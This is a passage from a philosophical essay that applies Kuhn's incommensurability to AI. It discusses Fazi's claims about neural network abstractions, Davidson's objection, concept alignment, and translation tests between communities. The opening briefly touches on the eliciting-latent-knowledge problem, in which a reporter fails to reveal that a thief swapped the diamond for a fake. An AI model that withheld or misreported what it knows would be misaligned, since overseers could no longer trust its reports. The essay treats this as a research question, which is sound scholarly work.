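One reply is that a reporter could say when a question has no settled answer, and people could then avoid plans that lead to such cases. That addresses much of the worry about the SmartVault, since a thief who leaves a perfect fake has plainly stolen the diamond. But the reporter would have to know which new circumstances make it unclear whether a word applies. It is unusual for a machine to move a patient's air, but hardly anyone thinks that being on a ventilator alone makes it doubtful whether the patient is alive. A reporter needs some idea of what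 people value to flag the loss of brain function and ignore the ventilator.

*Concept Alignment* (2024) argues for the opposite order, in which people and AI systems must share concepts before anyone can align their values. That is plausible in ordinary cases, since nobody can ask a system to protect patients if it has no concept of a patient. The two arguments conflict only if people have to settle all their concepts before considering any of their values.

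### Kuhn's term applied to machines

In *Beyond Human*, Fazi (2021) argues that people's abstractions are incommensurable with those of deep neural networks. She begins with AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go without studying any human games. She also considers a network that recognises handwritten zeros by detecting patterns of lighter and darker pixels, where a person sees something like an upright oval. She concludes that people and machines have no common ground in experience, and calls for a more radical notion of incommensurability than Kuhn's or Feyerabend's. She suggests that researchers who look inside these networks may find nothing to translate.

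The example of a network recognising zeros does not support so strong a conclusion. If the network works well, it and a person agree on nearly every zero, so they share a classification even though they reach it differently. People can't say how their own brains recognise an oval either. Kuhn's argument about planets concerned two classifications that grouped the same objects in conflicting ways, and he needed shared names such as "Mars" to describe how they differed. Researchers can also detect many human chess concepts in AlphaZero, which learned without human games. Fazi is more convincing when she follows Kuhn in separating translation from interpretation, and warns that efforts to make AI explainable often treat them as the same.

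Shane Denson has raised Davidson's objection to conceptual schemes against Fazi's later work on language models. In *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, Fazi replies that these models construct "a representational world within" and do not refer to "the world". If that were true of every model, ARC could not translate from the predictor to the world and then from the world to the human. But it is hard to believe that a predictor does not refer to the world if it correctly forecasts when a fake screen will rip.

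*AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024) answers Davidson more directly. His method of interpreting a speaker from scratch depends on finding beliefs, desires or rational action. An AI system may have no desires and only something like beliefs, so the method might produce no translation. This is another reason to doubt that Davidson's argument applies to machines, but it does not show that any existing machine has untranslatable thoughts.

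Some papers use Kuhn to discuss matters other than the gap between people and machines. *The Denario project* (2025) asks whether language models will bring about a new paradigm of machine-assisted science or leave scientists in permanent routine, which is a question about how scientists work. Takahashi (2026), in *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others*, uses "alignment maps" and "transformation loss" to analyse how agents with different models of the world can communicate without merging those models into one. The idea that a mapping can lose something resembles Kuhn's later view that translation fails locally, although Takahashi is mostly concerned with disagreements among people.

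Hadari and Koberda propose a stricter test for partial translation between mathematical communities. Among the statements that a faithful translation covers, one should follow from others in the first language exactly when its translation follows from theirs in the second. They have no general method for finding such translations, and they add that translating the statements a community accepts may not convey its examples or ways of investigating. But the test would rule out translating Priestley's account of his lead experiment by choosing the best modern word for each use of "phlogiston", because this breaks the argument that connects those uses.
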